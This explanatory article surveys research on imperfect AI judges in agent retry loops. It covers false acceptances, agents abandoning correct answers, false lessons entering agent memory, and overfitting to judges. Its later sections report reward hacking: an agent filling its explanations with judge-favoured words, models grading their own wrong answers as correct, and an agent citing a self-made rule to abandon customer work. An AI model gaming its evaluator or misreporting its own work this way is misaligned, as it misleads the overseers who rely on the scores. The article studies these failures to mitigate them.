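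Real critics aren't independent either. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the extra runs found no additional errors, which suggests that most of their misses were systematic. Pooling different systems worked much better and found 93 of the 100 errors. But different models still have a lot in common. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of this overlap comes from noticing the same real problems, but agreement between two models is still weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

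Specific critiques partly make up for this because a reader can check them one claim at a time. In one example from *PremiseCheck*, a reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method only on Gopher, a language model that wasn't publicly available. But the paper reports results with a public model, so anyone who finds that passage can dismiss the objection. The reader would have to evaluate the whole paper again to check a score of 7/10.

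*PremiseCheck* automates this kind of check. A language model first rewrites a comment as a few explicit claims without seeing the paper. A cheaper model then estimates the probability p that each claim is true, and the comment receives the lowest of these estimates:

s = min(p₁, …, pₖ)

One false claim is therefore enough to give the whole comment a low score. In random pairs of one false and one correct comment, the method scored the false one lower 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did about as well when it read the whole paper for each comment, at roughly twice the cost. The cases were difficult, since expert reviewers had made many of the mistakes. Checking a claim still requires a capable checker, and errors of judgement can't be checked by looking up a passage.

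Checking a critique also can't reveal what it leaves out. Litvak's study included seven errors that every system missed, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about it. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose the better answer in 76% of one set of difficult pairs but in only 37% of those where the worse answer left out an important qualification.

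## What wrong feedback does to the next attempt

A false acceptance ends the retry loop on a wrong answer, while a false rejection makes the agent revise a right answer and may lead it to make that answer wrong. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that software tests can miss unusual inputs and so pass faulty programs, and that automatic checkers for mathematics often recognise only some valid answers and reject the rest.

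### The ceiling set by false acceptance

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task until the judge accepts one. Each attempt is right with probability p. The judge accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability g. On any attempt, the judge accepts a right answer with probability p(1 − g) and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the agent tries again with the same odds. If it can keep trying forever, the chance that the loop ends on a right answer is therefore

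p(1 − g) / (p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, f = 0.1 and g = 0, this is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%. Lowering p to 0.1 reduces it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the success rate after N attempts is exactly the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that the judge accepts any one attempt. The table shows the results for the two examples.

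| Attempts allowed | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 73% | 34% |
| 10 | 80% | 46% |
| 20 | 81% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 81% | 53% |

A more accurate judge raises the ceiling on the agent's success rate, while extra attempts only bring the agent closer to it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct (p = 0.3), halving the false acceptance rate f from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the ceiling from 81% to 90%. False rejections matter less because the agent tries again after each one. With f at 0.1, raising the false rejection rate g from 0 to 0.2 lowers the ceiling from 81% to 77%, although the agent also needs more attempts.

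Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by retrying. They used two collections of short programming problems, each with its original tests and a much larger set. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used the larger set to check whether it was correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

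Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their programs that passed the tests were wrong. This follows partly from the formula, since a lower p means a lower ceiling even if the judge catches the same share of each model's mistakes. Iyengar found that the tests pass a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler. Stronger models still do better because they write fewer wrong programs.

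### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The formula applies to one task with a fixed p. Across many tasks, the agent solves the easy ones early, so the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard.

Stroebl and colleagues modelled retries with an imperfect judge for Llama 3.1 8B. They counted 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. Their judge accepted every correct program and 25% of the incorrect ones. From these values, we calculate that 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second, 42% on the third and 38% on the fourth.

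From the third attempt on, the judge is more likely to accept a wrong program than a right one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In experiments with real programs, Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined.

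Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics while collecting answers to use as training data. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted and judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the answers found far fewer errors, at most 24% even in the last group. A developer who used either one to measure the problem would have underestimated it by about half or more.

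Feedback can raise the ceiling by improving later attempts. If p is 0.3 on the first attempt and a critique raises it to 0.6 on all later ones, with f still at 0.1, the ceiling rises from 81% to 89%. The gain would be smaller if the agent also learned from the critique how to get wrong answers past the judge.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can help or hurt. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects all wrong answers except a convincing 10%, which it accepts 70% of the time. With one verdict per answer, f is 0.07 and the ceiling for p = 0.3 is 85%. With a majority of very many verdicts, the judge accepts every right answer and every convincing wrong one, so f rises to 0.1 and the ceiling falls to 81%. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the ceiling when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. With language-model judges,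 voting lowered the ceiling on the MATH-500 mathematics problems but not on GPQA's science questions. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges.

Software can also choose the agent's most common answer instead of using a judge, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that more attempts don't help on problems where the most common answer is wrong. In Iyengar's example, the accuracy of voting with Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems levelled off near 43%, although the model found the right answer at least once on 98% of them.

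### Right answers that agents abandon

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested what agents do when feedback challenges a right answer. The agent read a short scenario and said whether a claim about cause and effect was valid. It then received one of six messages and answered again. GPT-4o wrote some of the critiques after reading the scenario and the agent's reasoning, but without seeing the correct answer. Others came from the benchmark. The table shows how often the agents corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones.

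| Message after the first answer | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong answers corrected | GPT-4 Turbo: right answers abandoned | GPT-5.2: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| "Incorrect", with the benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| "Incorrect", with GPT-4o's critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o's critique of the causal reasoning, no verdict | 55.9% | 0% | 0% |
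| GPT-4o's critique without causal terms, no verdict | 34.5% | 0% | 0% |

On a yes/no question, a verdict of "incorrect" implies that the other answer is right, so an agent that relied only on the judge would switch every time. When told "incorrect", GPT-4 Turbo switched 82% of its wrong answers but only 31% of its right ones, so its decision to switch also depended on its own assessment of the problem.

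The rates for abandoned answers are imprecise because each is based on only about 49 correct answers. The 30.6% rate is 15 of 49, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%, and a result of 0 in 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The GPT-5.2 results are also less reliable because the model's error rate on first answers was 3.7% in an earlier run but about 99% in this one, with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suggest that the provider may have changed the model. An error rate that high would leave only about ten right answers in the set, so it is unclear where the 49 came from. GPT-4 Turbo's results are more trustworthy, but that model is much older.

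In a study with far more cases, *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. At three stages of training, they tested it on 5,000 reactions and sent the same follow-up message whether its answer was right or wrong. When told its answer was incorrect, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The table shows the results at the final stage, where 41.6% of first answers were right.

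| What followed the first answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral request to review it | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| A warning that there might be a problem | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| A statement that it was incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| A fresh attempt, without the first answer or any feedback | 25.1% | 17.4% |

The model corrected few answers partly because a wrong answer is harder to fix by guessing on this task than on a yes/no question. Rejecting a yes/no answer leaves only one other, but a reaction has a huge number of conceivable products. The neutral request explicitly allowed the model to keep its answer, while the message that called the answer incorrect also told the model to find its mistake and give the correct product. The model may therefore have abandoned some answers because it was following that instruction.

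The model also had little to support its answer, because the chat software removed its earlier reasoning and left only the final product. It had been trained on worked solutions in which steps were rarely reconsidered. Aneesh and colleagues didn't repeat the test on their larger model, so the result may not apply to stronger agents.

Larger models can also do worse after feedback. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-max feedback that contained no new facts about the question. On a biology benchmark, its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. The model corrected 4.7% of all its answers but changed 7.0% from right to wrong, or about 14% of the answers that had been right. The percentages fit a test of 172 questions, which would mean a net loss of only four answers. On chemistry and earth science, the model corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled.

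### When the damage outweighs the repairs

These experiments exaggerate the harm from an ordinary judge, because they challenged every right answer. A real judge rejects a right answer only with probability g. If agents correct a share m of the wrong answers they are told to revise and abandon a share d of the right ones, one round of revision changes accuracy by

(1 − p)(1 − f)m − pgd

Feedback improves results when the agent corrects a wrong answer that the judge caught, and worsens them when the agent abandons a right answer that the judge rejected.

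For the chemistry model at its final stage, with f = 0.1, revision helps as long as the judge rejects fewer than 25% of right answers. For GPT-4 Turbo, which was right 87.5% of the time and responded to "incorrect" as in the first table, the limit is 34%. For an agent that is right 90% of the time but responds to rejection like the chemistry model, the limit is 2%. A judge that helps a weak agent can therefore harm a stronger one, which has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

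A judge with a long rubric can easily exceed such a limit. As calculated earlier, a judge that wrongly fails each of ten criteria 5% of the time sends back 40% of faultless drafts. The loss may be smaller for a report than in these experiments, though, because a bad revision might remove one correct figure and leave the rest intact.

### Whether a critique protects right answers

When the feedback is a verdict without an explanation, the agent has only its own work to check. The agent can check the claims in a critique, but a false claim also gives it a plausible reason to replace something correct, such as the gas price in the school heating report, with an error.

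Chang and Geng found that adding the benchmark's critique to the word "incorrect" cut the share of right answers that GPT-4 Turbo abandoned from 31% to 6%. This critique was an explanation written to support the correct answer, so when the agent was already right, the critique seems to have contradicted the verdict and made the mistake easy to spot. A mistaken judge would be more likely to write a critique that defends its verdict, so critiques may offer less protection in practice.

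GPT-4o's critiques are a more realistic test because GPT-4o didn't know the right answers. With these critiques, GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 5 of 49 right answers instead of 15. GPT-5.2 abandoned 27%, only slightly fewer than with no critique. So a critique can help an agent resist a false verdict, but not reliably.

When the agents received GPT-4o's critiques without a verdict, they never abandoned a right answer. But GPT-4o may have found little to object to in the right answers, so this result doesn't show that wrong critiques are harmless. A harder test would pair right answers with specific, confident and false objections, like the nonexistent connections GPT-4 cited when critiquing its map colourings.

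GPT-4 Turbo also corrected fewer of its wrong answers when the verdict was left out: 56% with the causal critique alone, compared with 85% when the message also said "incorrect". By the formula, treating the measured rates as exact, sending the message after every answer, right or wrong, would raise accuracy by about 7 points with the critique alone and by about 2 with the verdict added. The bare word "incorrect" would lower accuracy by about 17 points. If only rejected answers received the message, adding the verdict would be better as long as the judge rejected fewer than about a third of right answers. A developer with a reasonably accurate judge should therefore include the verdict, while one who asks for a critique of every draft should leave it out.

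The strength of the wording matters too. In the chemistry study, the model lost about a third as many right answers when warned that there might be a problem as when told outright that it was wrong, but it also made fewer corrections. Scalar scores may work similarly, with 8/10 prompting a small change and 2/10 a new answer, but neither study tested scores.

### Limiting the damage

A developer could have the judge confirm each rejection before the agent revises. Suppose p = 0.3, the judge makes each kind of error 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. With one check per answer, the ceiling is 79%. Requiring two rejections to send an answer back cuts false rejections from 10% to 1%. But it also gives a wrong answer two chances to pass, so false acceptances rise to 19% and the ceiling falls to 69%.

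If both checks must instead accept an answer, false acceptances fall to 1% and the ceiling rises to 97%, but the judge sends back 19% of right answers. This trade-off is good when the agent starts each attempt afresh, and worse when it revises earlier answers and is inclined to abandon them. When the checks disagree, the software could avoid some of this trade-off by keeping the answer and asking for a fresh attempt without telling the agent that the answer was wrong. All these gains shrink when both checks make the same mistakes.

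At its final stage, the chemistry model also corrected almost three times as many wrong answers when it started again as when it was told that it was incorrect, and it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Verma similarly found that small programming models did better without seeing their failed attempts.

Keeping the earlier answer also lets the software undo a false rejection, if it has some way to choose between the versions. Aneesh and colleagues took the most common of nine independent answers, which raised the final model's accuracy from 41.6% to 54.0% without a judge. Voting works for chemical products because the software can count identical answers. For reports, it would need a judge to compare the drafts, and a judge that misread a source the first time may misread it again.

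Developers can also estimate the error rates of the judge and agent before deciding how many retries to allow. Iyengar's planning method does this using a small set of tasks with known answers, then chooses how to divide the computation between attempts and checks. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available plan. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

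Training can make an agent better at deciding when to change its answer, although this alters the model's weights. Xu, Zhou and colleagues first rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model only for whether its final answer was right. With this training, the model corrected 3.9% of all answers after feedback, up from 2.8%, but it also changed 3.7% from right to wrong, up from 2.7%. A different reward gave the model credit for correcting a wrong answer or keeping a right one, and a large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this reward and more weight on the second answer, the model corrected 8.1% of answers and changed only 1.7% from right to wrong. Adding a separate model to settle the final answer raised the first figure to 13.5%, but also raised the second to 4.6%.

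## How wrong lessons persist in an agent's memory

A judge's wrong rejection of an answer can harm later tasks if the agent writes a lesson from it and reads that lesson before those tasks. Suppose the judge objects to the correct gas price in the school heating report. The agent removes the price and writes a reflection: "Prices from energy suppliers' websites are unreliable, so leave them out." The software stores the reflection and retrieves it when the council later asks for a report on heating its libraries, because the two tasks are similar. The agent leaves out the suppliers' prices, and the judge rejects the new report because it lacks running costs. The agent then writes another reflection with the first one still in its context, and may conclude that it needs even stricter rules about sources.

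An agent that avoids citing a supplier's price because of a mistaken reflection in its memory gets no feedback showing that the price would have been fine. Deleting the reflection would solve the problem, since the model's weights haven't changed, but someone first has to notice that it is wrong.

### Reflections that repeat themselves

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, call this kind of stored false belief "memory confabulation". They reanalysed old logs of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5. To find memories that had stopped changing, they calculated

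R = near-copies / (reflections − 1)

where a near-copy is a reflection whose wording closely matches an earlier one on the same task. The first reflection has nothing to copy, so the formula leaves it out. They call a memory "frozen" if R is at least 0.5.

In ALFWorld, the simulated house from the original Reflexion study, the agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of 134 tasks, and its memory froze on 16 of those 50. It wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none named the object it had to find. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation restated the correct task before every attempt. Those 14 reflections were clearly false, but the others may not all have been, because a reflection can describe the mistake correctly without naming the object.

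The agent needed 7.6 attempts on average when its memory froze and 1.5 when it didn't. Some of this difference comes from how freezing is measured, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has no chance to repeat it.

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the memory caused the failures by wiping it before every attempt and giving the agent ten attempts at each of the 16 tasks. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts with its memory. It failed the other 14 even without the memory, so the test showed harm in only two cases. The results for those 14 are also hard to interpret, because the study lists solve times of 2 to 14 attempts for the original runs but counts none of the 16 tasks as solved. If the times are right, the agent solved some tasks with its faulty memory that it couldn't solve without it.

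The next question is whether more detailed feedback prevents frozen memories. The table shows how often they occurred in four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Feedback | Frozen memories |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Pass/fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| Question answering | Pass/fail | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| Simulated house | Pass/fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Programming | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

Dixit and colleagues argue that a pass/fail verdict leaves the agent to guess what went wrong, while a unit test identifies the check that failed. In online shopping, 56% of the frozen reflections described the failure ("I clicked the wrong item") without explaining which requirement the item broke. But the four sets of tasks differ in much more than their feedback, since writing a short function is very different from searching a shop or a house. The question-answering figure also measures something else,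 the share of questions the agent never got right in seven attempts. And with only 23 programming problems, the gap between 17% and 32% could be due to chance.

Dixit and colleagues then tried a repair in which a program, rather than the agent, identified the failures. It searched the log for repeated commands and commands that had no effect, and added them to the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task, so the agent could have copied the name from there. The average R fell from 0.64 to 0.10, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. A later model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without the repair and solved only two tasks, which suggests that an agent may remember its task correctly and still be unable to do it.

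### Lessons from bad luck

Accurate feedback can also produce a bad lesson, because good decisions sometimes fail by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 current models on 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices. Each task offered two tools that cost the same, along with a log of hundreds of runs in which the better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%.

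In the main test, a scripted agent used the better tool and got a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from this run using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure should hardly matter, since it would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%. Yet the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had a lesson written after the failure, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. In both cases, they had the same log and information about the failure. When the lesson was written after a success, the rate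 was also 0.4%.

The models already had all the evidence in the lesson, so either its advice or its restatement of the failure must have influenced them. Nakayashiki proposes distinguishing these two influences with a note that records the failure but gives no advice.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was about 18 points, but it could be reasonable to suspect that the tool still had a fault.

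Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added three sentences instructing the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, not by its outcome. The second replaced the separate instructions for each outcome with a single neutral one, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed.

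| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, judging the decision | Lesson, neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
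| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Three models never chose the worse tool in this test, while Qwen chose it in 39% of cases. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they wrote the lessons or how they used them. The neutral instruction worked better on average, but neither change clearly helped Mistral. All the failures were temporary, so it is unclear whether a model with the neutral instruction would also fail to learn that a tool had really broken.

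ReasoningBank's original instruction for failures is to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent that next time. This assumes that the agent did something wrong, which may be why the models found something to change. In one case, Qwen sensibly advised switching to the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice at the start of a new run and chose the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was normal for a tool that fails about once in eight runs.

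Tests with planted bad advice can miss an agent's tendency to be misled by its own lessons. Kimi K3 never followed planted advice to use the worse tool in 1,024 trials, but lessons it wrote itself misled it 12.5% of the time.

### Wrong causes and overly broad rules

In Nakayashiki's experiment, the agent had a reliable log to check the lesson against. Most agents have only a record of their own attempt, which they can easily misread. For *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had people compare stored lessons with the failed attempts that produced them. The table shows how often two models made each kind of error when using Evo-Harness, a system that turns failed attempts into general guidance. One lesson could contain several errors.

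| Error | Qwen3.5-27B, simulated house | GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated house | Qwen3.5-27B, customer service | GPT-5.6 Sol, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a harmful step as a success | 29.9% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 31.7% |
| Blames the wrong cause | 38.6% | 31.0% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Drops a condition or overstates certainty | 31.5% | 25.7% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| Gives harmful advice | 36.2% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 26.8% |

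GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer errors in seven of the eight comparisons but still blamed the wrong cause in about a third of its lessons. These rates may be higher than in an ordinary retry loop, because the agents never saw the verdicts and did not know that the software had selected only their failures. The model had also already failed these tasks three times.

In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent described the exhaustive search as a success and recommended it for future tasks. In an online shop, the agent learned that it had to click "Back to Search" before starting a new search. It stored this as a rule to click the button whenever it was on a results page, which would stop it from opening any products.

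Another bad rule shaped how an agent handled later cases. After failing to help a customer with a phone problem, the agent wrote that it should hand the case to a human if the customer couldn't follow three explanations. In a later case, a customer asked exactly which buttons to press. The agent was about to explain, then cited the rule and transferred the case with six necessary steps undone. In another case, the agent confused the customer by asking for menu items that didn't exist, then gave that confusion as its reason for a transfer. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these cases without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway.

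Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that broad lessons did more damage than specific ones. They tested lessons on tasks that looked similar to the original but required different behaviour, and on tasks the agent could already solve. Many lessons helped with closely related tasks but hurt performance on the lookalikes. Some of these lessons became safer and remained useful when the researchers specified when to apply them.

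Removing false lessons isn't enough to make a memory useful. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, the agents did slightly better on retries of the original tasks in all five set-ups. But in four of the five, they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The correct lessons were often too specific to the task that produced them. Showing the agents the official verdicts and the reasons for them helped only a little with new tasks, while letting them learn from successful attempts helped more.

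### When the judge's errors enter memory

A faulty evaluator can also lead agents to store wrong lessons. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a bug in the evaluator rejected a web-browsing agent's right answer. The agents then looked for mistakes they hadn't made and stored spurious lessons about them. This evidence comes from reading individual memories, and the paper doesn't report how often such errors occur.

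Unclear tasks can also lead an agent to store an unhelpful lesson. On a shopping website, a user who ground their teeth asked to see something that could help. The evaluator expected a product such as a mouth guard, but the agent advised seeing a dentist. After failing the task, the agent stored a lesson about gathering more details before giving medical guidance, which was useless for shopping.

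A wrong method can also enter memory because it sometimes works. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent stored the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula later. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect in Nakayashiki's experiment, but the log in that experiment showed that the tool was unreliable.

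Ye and colleagues also measured whether memory helped overall. On one set of web tasks in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In random order, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points on average. The researchers then gave the model that wrote the lessons the verdict on each rubric item, the website's error messages and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. In one random order, these changes raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% of an agent with no memory.

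Agents in ordinary use often have no external judge and grade their own attempts before storing them. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured how often models marked their own wrong answers to factual questions as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 31% of the time, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The models then had these wrong answers in memory, labeled as correct.

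To show how such errors can build up, Asadolahi and colleagues use a simple model. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how strongly wrong memories affect it. If the agent marks wrong answers as correct with probability ℓ and right answers as correct with probability s, the share of newly trusted memories that are wrong is

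q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Suppose e₀ and ℓ are both 0.4 and s is 0.9. If memories had no effect on later answers, 23% of trusted memories would be wrong. With κ = 0.4, the wrong memories cause new errors, which also enter the memory. The wrong share levels off at 34%, and the agent's error rate rises from 40% to 54%.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated κ at about 0.38 for an agent that writes database queries, based on how its error rate rose with the share of wrong memories it retrieved. Difficult topics could raise both the error rate and the share of wrong memories, so the true effect of the memories may be smaller. A self-graded memory can still help overall. On a standard set of database tasks, the agent answered 54.0% correctly with such a memory and 52.4% without one. Lowering the scores of suspicious memories, without using the correct answers, raised its accuracy to 56.9%.

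### Testing a lesson before storing it

The simplest safeguard is to have another model check each memory, but this helps little if the second model makes the same mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues tried it on 300 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had stored with its own grades. The correlation between the stored scores and the truth was 0.22. It rose to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, but only to 0.27 when three judges' scores were averaged. When the checker could look up outside evidence, the correlation reached 0.81. In the heating report example, the checker would open the cited source before the agent stored a lesson about the gas price.

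Tang and colleagues go further and test what a lesson does to the agent's behaviour. The agent has to write each lesson in four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and how to verify that result. The software adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three groups of tasks:

- eight tasks where the lesson should help;
- 16 chosen to expose its faults, such as tasks that look similar but need different behaviour;
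- 16 that the agent can already solve.

By default, the software stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fails on no more than 5% of the second and lowers the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable kind of situation, the software narrows the lesson's condition and tests it once more. After storing a lesson, the software records its failures and stops using it if there are too many.

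In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. Another 101 improved results on similar tasks enough but were rejected for other reasons. An agent that stored every lesson that helped on similar tasks would have kept these too. On average, the 101 rejected lessons failed on 23% of the tasks designed to expose faults, compared with 1.3% for the lessons that passed. Without the fault-exposing tasks, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on a set of web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model judged the lessons instead, success fell to 36.7%.

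These experiments used older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. A small test can also still miss rare problems. For example, a lesson that does harm in one in ten situations has a 19% chance of passing all 16 test tasks.

The method also requires many runs. Testing one lesson on 40 tasks, with and without it, takes about 80, and the agent can propose up to three lessons after each task. The method also needs a reliable way to check every result automatically. Many web tasks have one, but heating reports don't, so someone at the council would have to read about 80 reports to test one lesson.

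## How retries against a score or critique overfit to the judge

When software keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts, it favours both good drafts and drafts that the judge overrates. Having an agent revise until the judge stops objecting has a similar effect, because the loop ends on a draft the judge accepts. Both methods can overfit to the judge, meaning that the judge's ratings rise while independently measured quality stalls or falls. Researchers often call this reward hacking, but it can happen without anyone intending it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate the scorer's mistakes.

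### Selecting errors along with quality

Suppose the true quality of drafts of the school heating report averages 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's random errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The software keeps the draft with the highest rating. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, we can calculate the average true quality of the draft it keeps.

| Drafts to choose from | Rating of the draft it keeps | True quality of that draft |
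|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Half of the apparent improvement from choosing the highest-scoring draft is luck, but true quality rises too, so the choice is still worthwhile. The developer can remove the exaggeration by having the judge rate the chosen draft again.

Rating a draft a second time doesn't correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge rates ordinary drafts correctly and never above 8, but one draft in 50 contains an impressive table of invented costs. The judge gives such a draft 9 every time, although it deserves a 3. The best-rated of ten drafts has an 18% chance of containing the table, and the best-rated of 50 has a 64% chance, so extra attempts mostly make it more likely that the software selects a draft the judge overrates.

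Wahi notes that a judge can add the same amount to every score and still rank the drafts correctly, though this bias would make a loop with a fixed pass mark stop too early.

Feedback can also steer retries directly toward the judge's blind spots, so exploiting them doesn't require a lucky draft. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviewed legal documents. The new instructions made the agent fill its explanations with words the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults.

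Testing such an agent on new documents wouldn't expose the trick, because the same words would raise its scores from the same judge. In another of Wahi's loops, pass rates rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for revision and by 10.5 points on 19 other cases. The new instructions evidently also worked on cases they weren't written for, but a model graded both sets, so the agent could still have been learning what raises that model's grades. Ruling that out requires a held-out judge, whose ratings and criteria the agent never sees.

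### The 2024 essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared the judge in a retry loop with human raters. They had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times each, with the same model serving as the judge. The judge commented on each draft and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality.

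Two other sets of ratings did not influence the revisions. An "offline" judge, the same model again, rated each essay without access to the earlier drafts and comments. Three people also rated every essay using the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two sets of scores stayed close only for grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores lagged in the middle rounds but rose later.

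Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. This explanation is doubtful because the offline judge had the same weaknesses as the judge in the loop, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones. It seems more likely that the judge's standards drifted as it read its own earlier comments and the revisions that followed them.

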